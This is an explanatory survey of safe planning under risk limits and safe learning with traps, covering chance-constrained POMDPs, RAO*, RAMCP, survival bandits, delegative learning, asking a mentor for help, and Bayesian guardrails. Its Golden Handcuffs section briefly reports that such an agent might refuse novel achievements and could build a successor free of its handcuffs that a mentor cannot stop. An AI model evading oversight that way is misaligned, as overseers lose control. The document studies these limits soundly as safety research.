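Safe crossings provide much less evidence about rarer failures. If a faulty bridge collapses on only one crossing in 1,000, the first crossing carries a risk of one in 100,000, which is below many per-step thresholds. Twenty safe crossings reduce the probability of a fault only from 1% to 0.98%. Nearly all of the danger remains, and the robot would need thousands of crossings to learn much about whether the bridge is faulty.

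### What an inspection is worth

The robot could also inspect the bridge before using it. Suppose an inspection catches 90% of faults and never reports a fault in a sound bridge, and the robot takes another route if it finds one. Only missed faults can then cause a collapse, so the eventual risk falls from 1% to about 0.1%. A clean inspection lowers the probability of a fault about as much as 22 safe crossings would, but attempting those crossings would carry a 0.9% risk of losing the robot.

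The value of an inspection depends on how many more times the robot will cross. If a $100,000 robot will cross only once, an inspection prevents a 0.09% chance of losing it and is worth up to $90. If the robot will cross indefinitely, the inspection is worth up to $900. After 20 safe crossings, that value drops to about $110 because a hazard is much less likely to be present, so any inspection should happen early.

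A limit on total risk makes the inspection even more valuable. With a limit of 0.5%, the robot can cross an uninspected bridge six times before it must permanently take the long way round. After a clean inspection, it can cross any number of times.

Real inspections also raise false alarms. If this one wrongly rejected 5% of sound bridges, the robot would reject about 6% of all bridges, and only 15% of those would be faulty. A second inspection would cut the risk another tenfold if its errors were independent of the first's, but not at all if both relied on a camera that cannot see inside the steel.

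The averaging method in ACAS X assigns no value to an inspection, because it assumes that the uncertainty is about to disappear anyway. A planner that searches over future beliefs does value inspections. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a mining robot that doesn't know which of two types of ore it has found. One type has a 90% probability. Each type has its own mining mode, and using the wrong one is catastrophic. A safe mode works on either type, but only 60% of the time, and does nothing when it fails. A sensor can identify the ore, which takes one step. Success earns a reward of 100, which halves with every step.

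| Plan | Average payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mine for the likelier ore at once | 45 | 0 |
| Try the safe mode up to twice, then use the sensor | 37 | 6.25 |
| Try the safe mode once, then use the sensor | 35 | 12.5 |
| Use the sensor first | 25 | 25 |

An agent that maximises its average payoff never uses the sensor and destroys the operation one time in ten. The second plan is best if the payoff must never fall below 5, and the third is best if it must never fall below 12.

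This robot can't choose its actions from its belief alone. The safe mode fails equally often on both types of ore, so its failures provide no evidence about the type, and the belief stays at 90% and 10%. Yet under the second plan the robot tries the safe mode again after one failure and uses the sensor after two. It has to track both its belief and how much more payoff it needs, much as a planner with a failure budget has to track how much of the budget remains.

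The guarantee in this problem is absolute because it depends only on which states are possible, not on how probable they are. A robot that applied the same standard to the bridge would never cross without an infallible inspection, because a fault remains possible even after 1,000 safe crossings, when its probability is about 2 in 10⁴⁸.

### When the bridge wears out

Safe crossings are reassuring only if the fault is permanent. Now suppose that a sound bridge has a one-in-1,000 chance of developing a hidden fault after each crossing, and everything else stays the same.

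The robot starts with a 1% belief that the bridge is faulty. A safe crossing lowers this to 0.901%. Wear then adds about 0.099 percentage points, because a sound bridge has a 0.1% chance of becoming faulty, and the belief returns to exactly 1%. This happens after every crossing, so the robot faces a 0.1% risk each time, however long it has survived. Hidden wear makes repeated crossings of one bridge add up like separate risks, and the total over 1,000 crossings is again 63%.

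A robot that ignored the wear would dangerously underestimate the probability of a fault. After 100 safe crossings, it would estimate about 3 in 10 million, when the true probability was still 1%.

The robot now also has to keep inspecting the bridge. Suppose each inspection independently catches 90% of faults, and a crew repairs every fault that is caught. If the robot inspects after every ten crossings, about 39% of new faults cause a collapse, mostly before the next inspection. The total risk over 1,000 crossings is then about a third. If the robot inspects before every crossing, only about 1% of faults cause a collapse, and the total risk falls to about 1.1%. The right interval depends on both how often faults appear and how quickly a hidden fault causes a collapse.

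### A risk limit for an agent with beliefs

*Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (2019) defines a chance-constrained POMDP as an ordinary POMDP, in which states are hidden, with a set of risky states and a limit on the probability of ending up in one. The agent can take no further action once it enters a risky state. Its goal is to find the policy that maximizes expected reward while staying within the limit.

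To calculate the risk, the planner restricts its belief to histories without failure, because a robot about to cross the bridge for the second time must have crossed it safely the first time. After the first crossing, the possibilities are a collapsed bridge (0.1%), a faulty bridge still standing (0.9%) and a sound bridge (99%). The planner removes the collapse and rescales the rest to sum to 100%, which puts the probability of a fault at 0.901%.

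Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived the execution risk for POMDPs in this way. Vulcan later used the same quantity for fully observed problems. Let r(b) be the probability, under belief b, that the last action has led to a risky state. Then

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × the sum over observations o of P(o) × er(b_o).

Here P(o) is the probability of observation o after the next action, given no failure so far, and b_o is the belief after that observation. For two crossings of the permanent-fault bridge, the formula gives 0.1% + 99.9% × 0.0901%, or 0.19%. The calculation accounts for what the robot learns by surviving, because each time it conditions on no failure, the belief in a fault falls.

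This definition suits failures that end the run better than failures the agent doesn't notice, such as a rover contaminating a sample and driving on. The rover's belief about the world should include the possibility of contamination, but the belief it uses to calculate risk leaves that possibility out. In *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) point out that the planner then needs two sets of probabilities for its future observations, one for rewards and one for risk.

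### How RAO\* searches

Santana and colleagues' algorithm, RAO\*, builds a graph of possible futures starting from the robot's current belief. At each belief the planner chooses an action, and each possible observation leads to a new belief. Even a short horizon produces too many beliefs to examine them all, so the algorithm uses two estimates to select which ones to examine.

The planner uses two deliberately optimistic estimates, one of future reward that is never too low and one of future risk that is never too high. If a branch is too dangerous even by the optimistic risk estimate, the planner can discard it without losing any acceptable policy.

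For example, suppose a robot has a 1% limit and its next action carries a 0.2% risk. By the survival formula for a failure budget, the average risk after a safe step can be at most 0.8016%. The robot will then see either clear air or fog, with equal probability. If the risk after fog is at least 1%, that uses up 0.5 points of the average. The risk after clear air can therefore be at most

(0.8016% − 0.5 × 1%) / 0.5 = 0.603%.

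If the optimistic estimate for clear air is above 0.603%, no policy that starts with this action can meet the limit, so the planner prunes the action.

Zhitnikov and Indelman stress that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for an action to be safe. In the example, an estimate of 0.5% for clear air would keep the action in the graph even if its true risk were 2%. The planner still has to check the actions that remain after pruning.

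Santana and colleagues tested RAO\* on two problems, restoring a power supply and planning for autonomous science agents. Power restoration suits the test because switching on a line can reveal a hidden fault but can also feed it. Given enough time, the algorithm finds the best policy for a fixed number of steps among those that make no random choices. Ayton and Williams say it solves very large problems quickly when its estimates are good, but that good estimates are hard to design for an unfamiliar environment. In the worst case, it recomputes the best policy every time it adds states and can end up going through every possible policy.

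Santana's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Dynamic execution of temporal plans with sensing actions and bounded risk*, made RAO\* part of a larger system called CLARK, which also schedules activities of uncertain length. Santana contrasts this approach with planning for the lowest possible risk, which is often too cautious to be useful. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses RAO\* as the high-level planner for a self-driving car. One limitation is that its model treats actions as a simple sequence and leaves out how long each takes, which matters when two cars are merging.

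### Why a limit makes planning harder

A limit on total risk prevents a planner from dealing with each possible future separately, as with the drone that had to plan for fine and bad weather together. This makes planning hard even with only two steps, one action and a fully visible state. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* proves that finding the best policy in that case is NP-hard, which means in practice that no known method is fast on every large instance. The proof uses the knapsack problem, the problem of packing the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit.

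For example, a robot will arrive at one of three equally likely sites, where it can drill or stop. Its total risk must not exceed 2%.

| Site | Value of drilling | Risk of drilling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1.2% |
| B | 100 | 2.4% |
| C | 120 | 3.6% |

Drilling at whichever site comes up carries an average risk of 2.4%, which is over the 2% budget. Site A offers the most value for its risk, followed by B. But if the robot plans to drill at those two, it has too little budget left for C. The best plan is to drill at B and C and stop at A, which uses exactly the whole budget. With three sites, anyone can check all the combinations, but with 50 there are about 10¹⁵.

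Near-best plans are easier to find. The same paper presents a method that respects the limit and comes within any chosen percentage of the best reward. Its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem and the precision required. The method works for a fixed, short horizon, which covers some practical cases. A self-driving car, for example, may need to plan only about ten seconds ahead, although it would still have to carry its remaining budget from one plan to the next.

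The paper also points out that the most rewarding early actions may use all the permitted risk, leaving no acceptable action for the rest of the plan. RAO\* can then report that a problem has no solution when one exists. The proposed alternative lets a plan end early with a safe manoeuvre. An underwater glider, for instance, can change its buoyancy and float to the surface at any time.

### Limiting the chance of a poor run

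A mission can fail without any single bad event, as when a prospecting robot avoids every hazard but returns with nothing. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018), in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, set a minimum payoff and a limit on the probability of falling below it. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected payoff among those that meet the limit.

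They give the example of a policy that pays 10,000 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, for an average of 100. Another pays 100 with a probability of 99%, for an average of 99. A pure expected-value maximiser chooses the first policy. If the payoff has to be at least 50 in 95% of runs, only the second qualifies.

The payoffs in their problem are discounted, so the distant future matters very little and the planner can stop at a finite horizon. If each step counts 5% less than the one before and rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after step 117 adds less than 0.05 to the payoff.

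Discounting weakens the guarantee against accidents here, as it does with other discounted limits. With the same discount, losing a machine worth 1,000 at step 200 lowers the payoff by only about 0.035, so a policy could wreck the machine late enough in every run and still meet its target.

The planner can turn the finite problem into a chance-constrained POMDP by adding the time and the payoff so far to each state and treating a final state as risky if its payoff is too low. RAO\* can then solve it in principle, but Chatterjee and colleagues raise two objections.

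One limitation is that RAO\* considers only policies without random choices, which can have a much lower expected payoff than policies with them. With a 5% limit on catastrophic failure, the best such plan for the mining robot is to try the safe mode once and then mine for the likelier ore, for an average payoff of 39. Tossing a coin to choose between mining at once and using only the safe mode averages about 41, at a risk of exactly 5%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the user. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* suggests that people rarely trust random choices in safety-critical systems.

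The more serious objection concerns what happens when time runs out.

### Stopping the search early

A robot often has to act before its planner has finished. RAO\* can supply its best policy so far, but the risk it reports for that policy may be far too low, because it uses optimistic estimates for the parts of the future it has not searched. The simplest version sets the risk of those parts to zero.

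Chatterjee and colleagues construct a small example with a limit of two thirds on the probability of failure. When the search stops, the chosen policy has an estimated risk of one quarter, well below the limit. But the policy can also lead to a state that the search had not reached, so its true risk is three quarters, which is above the limit.

The optimism that makes pruning reliable also causes this error. The planner can use a risk estimate that is never too high to prove that a branch is unacceptable, but to prove that a branch is acceptable, it needs an estimate that is never too low.

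RAMCP, their own algorithm, extends POMCP, a popular planner that simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. RAMCP starts from the pessimistic assumption that the risk is 100%. Whenever a simulation finds a history that reaches the required payoff, the algorithm adds that history to a separate tree. If the histories in the tree have a combined probability of 97% under some policy, the risk of that policy is at most 3%, even if every other history falls short. RAMCP then uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to choose the best mixture of actions within the explored tree. The robot takes an action, observes the result and searches again.

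With a 1% limit, a tree that covers 97% is not enough, so the search has to continue. If time runs out, the robot must act anyway. Chatterjee and colleagues tested the time-limited version on classic POMDP problems and say that it only approximates the guarantee. A short search makes it overestimate a policy's risk, which is a better error than RAO\*'s.

Very small risk limits would be difficult to certify with this method. For a limit of one in a million, the tree has to contain good histories with a combined probability of at least 99.9999%. A robot that gets one of ten possible readings at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of readings. If these are about equally likely, no planner could examine enough of them. The planner would need an argument that covers many histories at once, such as the fact that the robot can't be lost on a sound bridge.

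### A limit on every branch

A limit on total risk applies to the average over everything the robot might observe. Suppose a delivery robot meets fog on 1% of its runs. Under one policy, it drives into the fog and always crashes, but is safe otherwise. Under another, it has a 1% risk of crashing whatever the weather. The total risk is 1% in both cases, so a 1% limit allows both policies, even though the first has the robot keep driving after it has seen fog and is certain to crash.

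Zhitnikov and Indelman object to chance constraints on these grounds. They say RAO\* partly avoids the problem by enforcing the constraint from each belief in the tree, not only at the start. This rules out the policy of driving into fog.

But a limit that must hold on every branch becomes harder to satisfy as the horizon grows, because longer runs are more likely to include an unlucky sequence of observations. Suppose each step has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a misleading reading that leaves the robot so unsure of its position that every action exceeds the limit. If a planner samples 100 possible futures of ten steps each, the chance that all of them stay within the limit is 37%. With futures of 100 steps, the chance falls to about one in 20,000, so a planner that rejects any policy with a branch over the limit would reject almost every policy.

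Zhitnikov and Indelman's alternative has two settings, δ and ε. A sequence of beliefs counts as safe if, at every step, the robot is in a safe state with probability at least δ. A policy is acceptable if the sequence of future beliefs is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is zero, every possible sequence must be safe, while an ε of 5% allows unsafe sequences with a total probability of up to 5%.

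The planner estimates this share from a sample of possible futures and can stop as soon as the remaining samples can't change the result. With 200 sampled futures and an ε of 5%, it can reject an action after finding 11 unsafe futures or accept it after finding 190 safe ones. The actions that remain after pruning need no further check, unlike in RAO\*. In simulations of a robot navigating to a goal and tracking a target, Zhitnikov and Indelman found that their planner was much faster than a chance-constrained one and that the robot collided about as often with either.

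However, δ is a per-step threshold and has the usual weakness. By the union bound, the total risk over L steps can be as high as

ε + L × (1 − δ).

With ε at 1% and δ at 99.9%, the limit is 3% for 20 steps, and there is no limit for 1,000. To limit the risk of a long run, a designer has to tighten both settings and sample more futures as the number of steps grows. If one future in 10,000 is disastrous, a sample of 200 will include no disastrous futures 98% of the time.

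Researchers are still working on planners that are safe to interrupt. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) criticises existing methods of this type as unreliable and proposes a replacement. A 2025 poster from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory describes a planner for a rover that must complete its scientific task without draining its battery. The user sets the required probability of success, and the planner looks for the most valuable policy that achieves it. It uses a recursively constrained POMDP, which adds limits at the later beliefs the rover can reach, so that low risk in some situations can't compensate for too much risk in others. A demonstration in the laboratory's Mars Yard was still to come.

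### Questions that no algorithm can settle

An engineer might ask whether any policy gives a robot more than a 90% chance of eventually reaching a goal, with no limit on the number of steps. A computer can answer this efficiently if the robot can see the state. If the state is partly hidden, as in a POMDP, the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every model.

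The difficulty comes from how much information a belief can hold. Suppose a robot can't see whether a switch is on or off. One action turns the switch off with probability 1/2 if it is on, and another turns it on with probability 1/2 if it is off. If the robot believes the switch is on with probability x, the first action changes that probability to x/2 and the second changes it to x/2 + 1/2.

If the robot's belief starts at zero, its binary digits record every action the robot has taken, with the latest first. After the robot takes the second action twice and then the first action once, the belief is 0.011 in binary, or 3/8. So a robot in a world with only two states can have infinitely many beliefs, and a belief can store a message of any length. Theorists use encodings like this to build POMDPs in which reaching the goal depends on the outcome of an arbitrary computation. No algorithm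 can always tell whether a good enough policy exists, because such an algorithm could be used to solve problems that are known to have no algorithmic solution.

The engineer may still get an answer in a particular case. A computer can examine all plans of one step, then two steps, then three. If some policy has more than a 90% chance of success, its chance of having succeeded will pass 90% after a finite number of steps, and the search will eventually find it. If there is no such policy, the search may run forever, and the engineer can never be sure that it is time to give up.

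A fixed horizon removes this obstacle because it leaves only finitely many policies without random choices, and a computer can calculate the risk and reward of each. But the number of policies grows very fast with the horizon. With two actions and two possible observations, there are about 2 billion policies for five steps and about 10³⁰⁸ for ten. Methods like RAO\* are useful because they avoid evaluating most of them.

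A robot that can park safely can also follow a policy for 100 steps and then park for ever. Its total risk over an unlimited future then equals its risk over those 100 steps, which a computer can calculate. This approach may miss a better policy that keeps the robot moving, but the limit on total risk still holds.

### When the probabilities are uncertain too

The planners described so far treat the model's probabilities as known. A robust POMDP instead gives a range for each transition probability, and an imagined opponent chooses the worst values within those ranges at every step. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of ranges, such a problem is equivalent to a game between two players with limited information. Converting either problem into the other changes the distribution of payoffs only by a constant scale.

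Because the whole distribution is preserved, the equivalence holds for measures of risk as well as averages. One such risk measure is conditional value-at-risk, the average payoff over a chosen share of the worst runs, such as the worst 5%. Others penalise variance or give extra weight to bad outcomes.

For each of the four measures they study, Latha and colleagues ask whether the agent can guarantee more than a given value. When states are hidden, an algorithm can always answer this question for the total reward over a finite horizon, though the problem is at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. No algorithm can answer it in every case for the total reward over an infinite horizon or for the long-run average.

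Discounted rewards fall in between. An algorithm can approximate the best value as closely as desired, because later steps matter less and less. But whether that value exceeds an exact threshold is undecidable for the average and for conditional value-at-risk, and is an open question for the other two measures. The approximation is enough for most engineering purposes. For example, if the threshold is 90 and the approximation places the best value between 93 and 94, then the best value exceeds the threshold.

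Uncertainty about how often a faulty bridge collapses affects the estimated probability of a fault, but not the limit on total risk. Suppose a permanent fault causes a collapse on between 5% and 15% of crossings. After 20 safe crossings, the probability of a fault could be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.36%. The total risk still can't exceed 1%, even if an opponent picks a new collapse rate before every crossing. That limit depends only on the initial probability of a fault and on the fault being permanent. If the bridge can wear out, the robot also needs an upper limit on the rate of wear, and establishing one from safe crossings alone may take a long time.

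## Learning in a world with unknown traps

A shield can limit the total risk of a run if a designer supplies the probabilities that matter for safety. Without them, an agent has to learn about its world by acting in it, and some of its mistakes may be traps, which it can never undo.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a single choice between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. No learning method can do reliably well here, because the agent can find out only by acting, and its first choice is permanent. A guarantee therefore needs an extra assumption. Most of the theory assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake. Without that assumption, the agent must know something about the dangers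 beforehand or have somebody to ask.

### Why trying everything is fatal

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent cannot explore cautiously and still meet a natural standard for eventually acting well, called asymptotic optimality. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every world that a computer could simulate, its prospects eventually approach the best available from wherever it then is. The standard is lenient in that an agent stuck in a trap meets it, because nothing better is available there.

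The proof starts with an agent that has tried some sequence of actions 50 times and then gives it up. In some possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, the 51st attempt brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that is sure to become optimal in every possible world therefore has to make the 51st attempt. The same argument applies to the 52nd, and to every sequence of actions the agent keeps having the chance to try.

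Suppose one of those sequences destroys the agent with probability ε each time. The chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)^k, which goes to zero as the attempts continue, however small ε is. So the agent either destroys itself or ends up in a position where it no longer could, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. (They assume that the real world doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent that found such rewards could stop exploring.)

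One of the authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

An agent that weighs the downsides of exploring can make the same choice. In an example from the paper, one lever always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never starts working. The agent values each step's reward 10% less than the previous step's. At the start, there is a 25% chance that the second lever already works, and one pull raises the agent's expected score from 0.5 to about 0.59. If a pull at step 100 still gives nothing, the chance that the lever will ever work is below 1%, and another pull would lower the expected score to 0.46 at best, so the agent stops trying. It may miss the higher reward, but it also avoids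 any further risk from pulling the lever. This doesn't guarantee safety, because how soon the agent stops depends on its initial beliefs.

### A gambler who must not go broke

Some traps give warning, as in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, where Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) study an agent that repeatedly chooses among several slot machines with unknown odds. The agent starts with a budget B, each play changes the budget by −1, 0 or +1, and play ends if the budget runs out. They have medical trials in mind, where an ethics committee might stop the experiment if the treatments do too much harm.

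If a machine wins more often than it loses, an agent that plays it forever goes broke with probability

(chance of losing / chance of winning)^B.

A gambler who starts with 10 units and wins or loses one unit per bet, with a 60% chance of winning each time, has about a 1.7% chance of ever going broke. This total stays below 100% over an endless run of bets because a gambler who survives tends to get richer, so the risk of going broke falls.

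Suppose there are two machines, one like this and one with the odds reversed, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If it commits to one machine, its risk of ruin is 1.7% if it guessed right and 100% if it guessed wrong. If it instead gives each machine half the budget and abandons a machine that loses its half, its risk is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%, whichever machine is the good one. Neither plan is better in both cases, and Riou and colleagues prove that no policy is best in every environment, either for reward or for the risk of ruin.

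The lower bound applies to any division of the budget among the machines, and is based on the product of the probabilities that each machine, played alone, would lose its share. Any policy whose risk of ruin is below this product in one environment must have a risk above it in another. A policy that divides its budget and keeps to the shares has exactly this risk, so the bound is tight.

Under this bound, a gambler who knows which machine is good needs a budget of 35 to keep the risk of ruin below one in a million. If the good machine is hidden among nine losing ones and the gambler divides the budget equally among all ten, the gambler needs 350.

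The safest machine may also differ from the most profitable one. A machine that wins 10% of the time, loses 1% and otherwise does nothing gains only 0.09 per play on average, compared with 0.2 for the 60/40 machine. But with a budget of 5, it ruins the gambler once in 100,000 runs instead of once in eight. A sensible agent plays safe while its budget is small and explores once it can absorb some losses. Riou and colleagues' final algorithm does this by restarting its exploration each time its wealth passes a set level. This adds little to the risk of ruin, and if the algorithm avoids ruin, its average reward approaches that of the most profitable machine.

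### An advisor and a shrinking threshold

Many traps catch an agent at its first mistake, without the warning a gambler gets from a shrinking budget. The agent's remaining option is to ask for help. In Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act itself or let an advisor act in its place at each step. The basic version assumes that the advisor never falls into a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action at any step.

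The discussion under the online post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* describes the method. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses about the world and the advisor, and updates their probabilities as it learns. It picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and plans as if it were true. It discards hypotheses that become too improbable. It acts alone only if it is confident enough that the advisor could have taken the same action. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

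A parameter η controls how confident the agent has to be. Kosoy's guarantee limits the agent's regret, which is how far its expected reward falls short of the best policy's. As the agent gives more weight to the distant future, the regret goes to zero, and so does the value of η that gives the best guarantee. An agent with a longer horizon should therefore tolerate less doubt at each step, although the discussion doesn't give the rate at which this threshold should fall.

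A toy calculation suggests one. Suppose the agent wonders whether an unfamiliar action is a trap. Reducing its doubt to η takes 10 × ln(1/η) consultations, each of which costs one unit of reward, and the trap would cost all T units in the rest of the run. The expected loss is about

ηT + 10 × ln(1/η),

which is smallest at η = 10/T. For a run of 1,000 steps, the agent should act once its doubt is down to 1%. For a million steps, it should wait until the doubt is one in 100,000, for an expected loss of about 125 units. If it kept the 1% threshold, it would lose about 10,000.

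The threshold falls here as the run gets longer because the agent has more to lose. Risks don't accumulate as they do in a failure budget, because there is only one trap. If a new unfamiliar action also appeared every 1,000 steps, the same threshold would keep the total risk at about 1% however long the run, as dividing a failure budget equally would.

Cohen and colleagues describe Kosoy's agent as repeating only what it has seen the mentor do in the same state. According to the discussion, the agent can also generalise from one state to another, which matters because an agent in a large world rarely sees the same state twice.

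### When waiting is dangerous too

Asking for advice takes time, and sometimes a disaster is already on its way. Suppose that in the toy calculation each consultation also carries a chance h of a catastrophe that ends the run. Each one now costs 1 + hT, and the best threshold becomes

η = 10/T + 10h.

When h is one in a million, the threshold never falls below one in 100,000, however long the run, because beyond that point more checking is riskier than acting.

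Kosoy analysed this situation with a catastrophe MDP, which divides the states into three kinds. In a dangerous state a catastrophe is pending, and in a safe state somebody has averted it. In a corrupt state the agent can no longer trust its rewards or its advisor. The advisor must still avoid lasting damage in safe states, but in dangerous states it may allow such damage with a small probability δ per step.

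Let α be one minus the discount factor, so that 1/α is roughly the agent's horizon, and let τ be the average time that a good policy needs to reach safety. If catastrophes are frequent compared with the horizon, and τ is short compared with it, the regret is at most a constant times

δ × τ^(1/4) / α^(3/4).

Kosoy's example is like a bomb with a keypad. The code has n binary digits, and the bomb has a 1/n⁵ chance of going off at each step. The advisor presses keys at random, but has a fair chance of confirming the right code if it is on the screen and almost never confirms a wrong one. The agent knows that the code is one of a short list of candidates, so it can type one in, hand over control and see whether the advisor confirms it.

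With 30 digits, the advisor alone would need about a billion steps, and the bomb would almost certainly go off first. An agent with ten candidates might need 2,000 steps, at a risk of about one in 12,000. So the agent can avert a catastrophe that its advisor couldn't. The proven bound is much weaker than this estimate. In the example it shrinks only as n^(−1/4), which is still 0.43 at 30 digits, before multiplying by the constant in front.

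### How often to ask

A mentor's time is limited, so an agent that never stops asking for help isn't much use. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask whether an agent can become self-sufficient and still be safe. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving the run. The agent never observes these probabilities.

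They first show that, in general, an agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. For example, suppose situations are points on a line divided into 100,000 short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout, but knowing which one reveals nothing about the other sections. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 10,000 times learns about at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest it has to guess, and makes about 450,000 mistakes. On average, each mistake has only a one in 400,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the probability that at least one of them does is about two thirds.

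The positive result requires the mentor's behaviour to follow a pattern that the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. It also requires what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, which means the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. A doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably applies to a 3.1 mm spot. The agent follows its own best guess in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. As the horizon T grows, the total risk the agent adds beyond the mentor's goes to zero.

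The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues gives a simpler analysis and extends the result to MDPs in which the agent also has to earn rewards. If n numbers describe a situation, the agent counts it as familiar when it lies within

T^(−1/(n+1))

of a relevant earlier question. This is another threshold that tightens as the run gets longer. The number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), compared with T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the 2024 paper, whose bound on the extra risk shrinks faster.

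Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2025 method asks about 32,000 questions and makes about 32 mistakes over a million steps when each situation is described by one number. It acts without asking only when a situation is within 0.001 of one it has already asked about, so each mistake adds a risk of about one in 1,000, and the total extra risk is about 3%.

The agent becomes self-sufficient very slowly when situations are complicated. When each situation is described by ten numbers, the same formula gives more than 500,000 questions in a million steps, and the agent would need about 10⁴⁴ steps before it asked questions only 1% of the time. A camera image contains millions of numbers, so a practical system would need a much more compact measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent only has to judge how unfamiliar a situation is, which may be easier than describing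 it fully.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent that asks for help when it has something to lose. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe that a reward of −L is possible, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it believes it has little to gain from a novel scheme and a great deal to lose.

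The agent normally takes whatever action maximises its expected future reward, averaged over time and scaled to the size of a single step's reward. Two events make it hand over to a mentor:

- If that expected reward falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes the next step.
- At random times, which become rarer as the run goes on, a mentor takes over for a longer stretch so that the agent can learn from it.

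The first rule amounts to a probability threshold. If the agent thinks there is a chance p of receiving −L forever, its expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. This bound is −1 or less when p is at least 2/(L + 1), so with L at 2 million, the agent hands over when p reaches about one in a million.

That chance comes from the agent's beliefs, which give some weight to every world that a computer could simulate. In some of these worlds, the rewards turn to −L the first time a particular event happens. If the event has never happened, no amount of good experience counts against those worlds. Simpler worlds get more weight, so an event that a short program can recognise is enough to trigger a hand-over.

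Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if the shortest program that recognises an event is K bits long, and L is at least 2^(K+C) for some constant C, then the agent never brings about the event until a mentor has done so. Unlike a limit on risk per step, this guarantee doesn't weaken as the run gets longer. But each extra bit needed to recognise a danger doubles the required L, and C is unspecified, so the guarantee may not cover a catastrophe that takes a long program to recognise.

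Once the mentors have caused an event, the agent can gradually start to cause it too. If L is 1,000 times the required minimum, the mentors have to cause the event at least 36 times before the agent can.

The agent also learns to nearly match or beat its best mentor on all but about T^(2/3) of the first T steps. The expected number of safety hand-overs is finite even if the run never ends, although the bound grows in proportion to L. Exploratory hand-overs decline slowly: under the paper's schedule with a discount factor of 0.99, mentors are in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth.

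Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer could run the agent exactly. The agent also can't distinguish good novelties from bad ones, so it might refuse to achieve something that no mentor has achieved. It could also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be powerless to stop.

### A cautious committee

An agent might also check each action against every theory it considers plausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to consulting a committee of experts with different theories, one of whom is right. The average of their predictions could be badly wrong if the right expert is in the minority. The highest prediction of harm is a safe upper bound, but if the committee included experts with very implausible theories, at least one would object to every action and the agent could do nothing.

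They compromise by ranking the theories from most to least probable and keeping each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. The guardrail rejects an action if the chance of harm exceeds a threshold C under any remaining theory.

| Theory | Probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.01% |
| Second | 9% | 2% |
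| Third | 1% | 50% |

With α at 5%, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and uses the second one's estimate of 2%. If C is 1%, it rejects the action, although the average prediction of all three theories is 0.7%. With α at 0.5%, it would also keep the third theory and use that theory's estimate of 50%.

Misleading data can lower the true theory's probability, but under Bayesian updating, the chance that that probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. The proof relies on this bound. If α is smaller than δ times the starting value, the true theory stays on the committee for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is on the committee, the committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability.

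Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a ten-armed slot machine that explodes if it pays out too much, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. The agent had to learn which of 1,024 possible rules determined the payouts. It played 10,000 games of at most 25 pulls each, and a game also ended if the guardrail rejected every arm.

The guardrail rejected almost everything when α was near zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were frequent with α near one because it rejected few actions. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions. The theorem applies only when α is very small. Each rule starts with a probability of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with δ at 5% requires α to be below about one in 20,000. For larger α, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm from actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

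### From one action to a whole run

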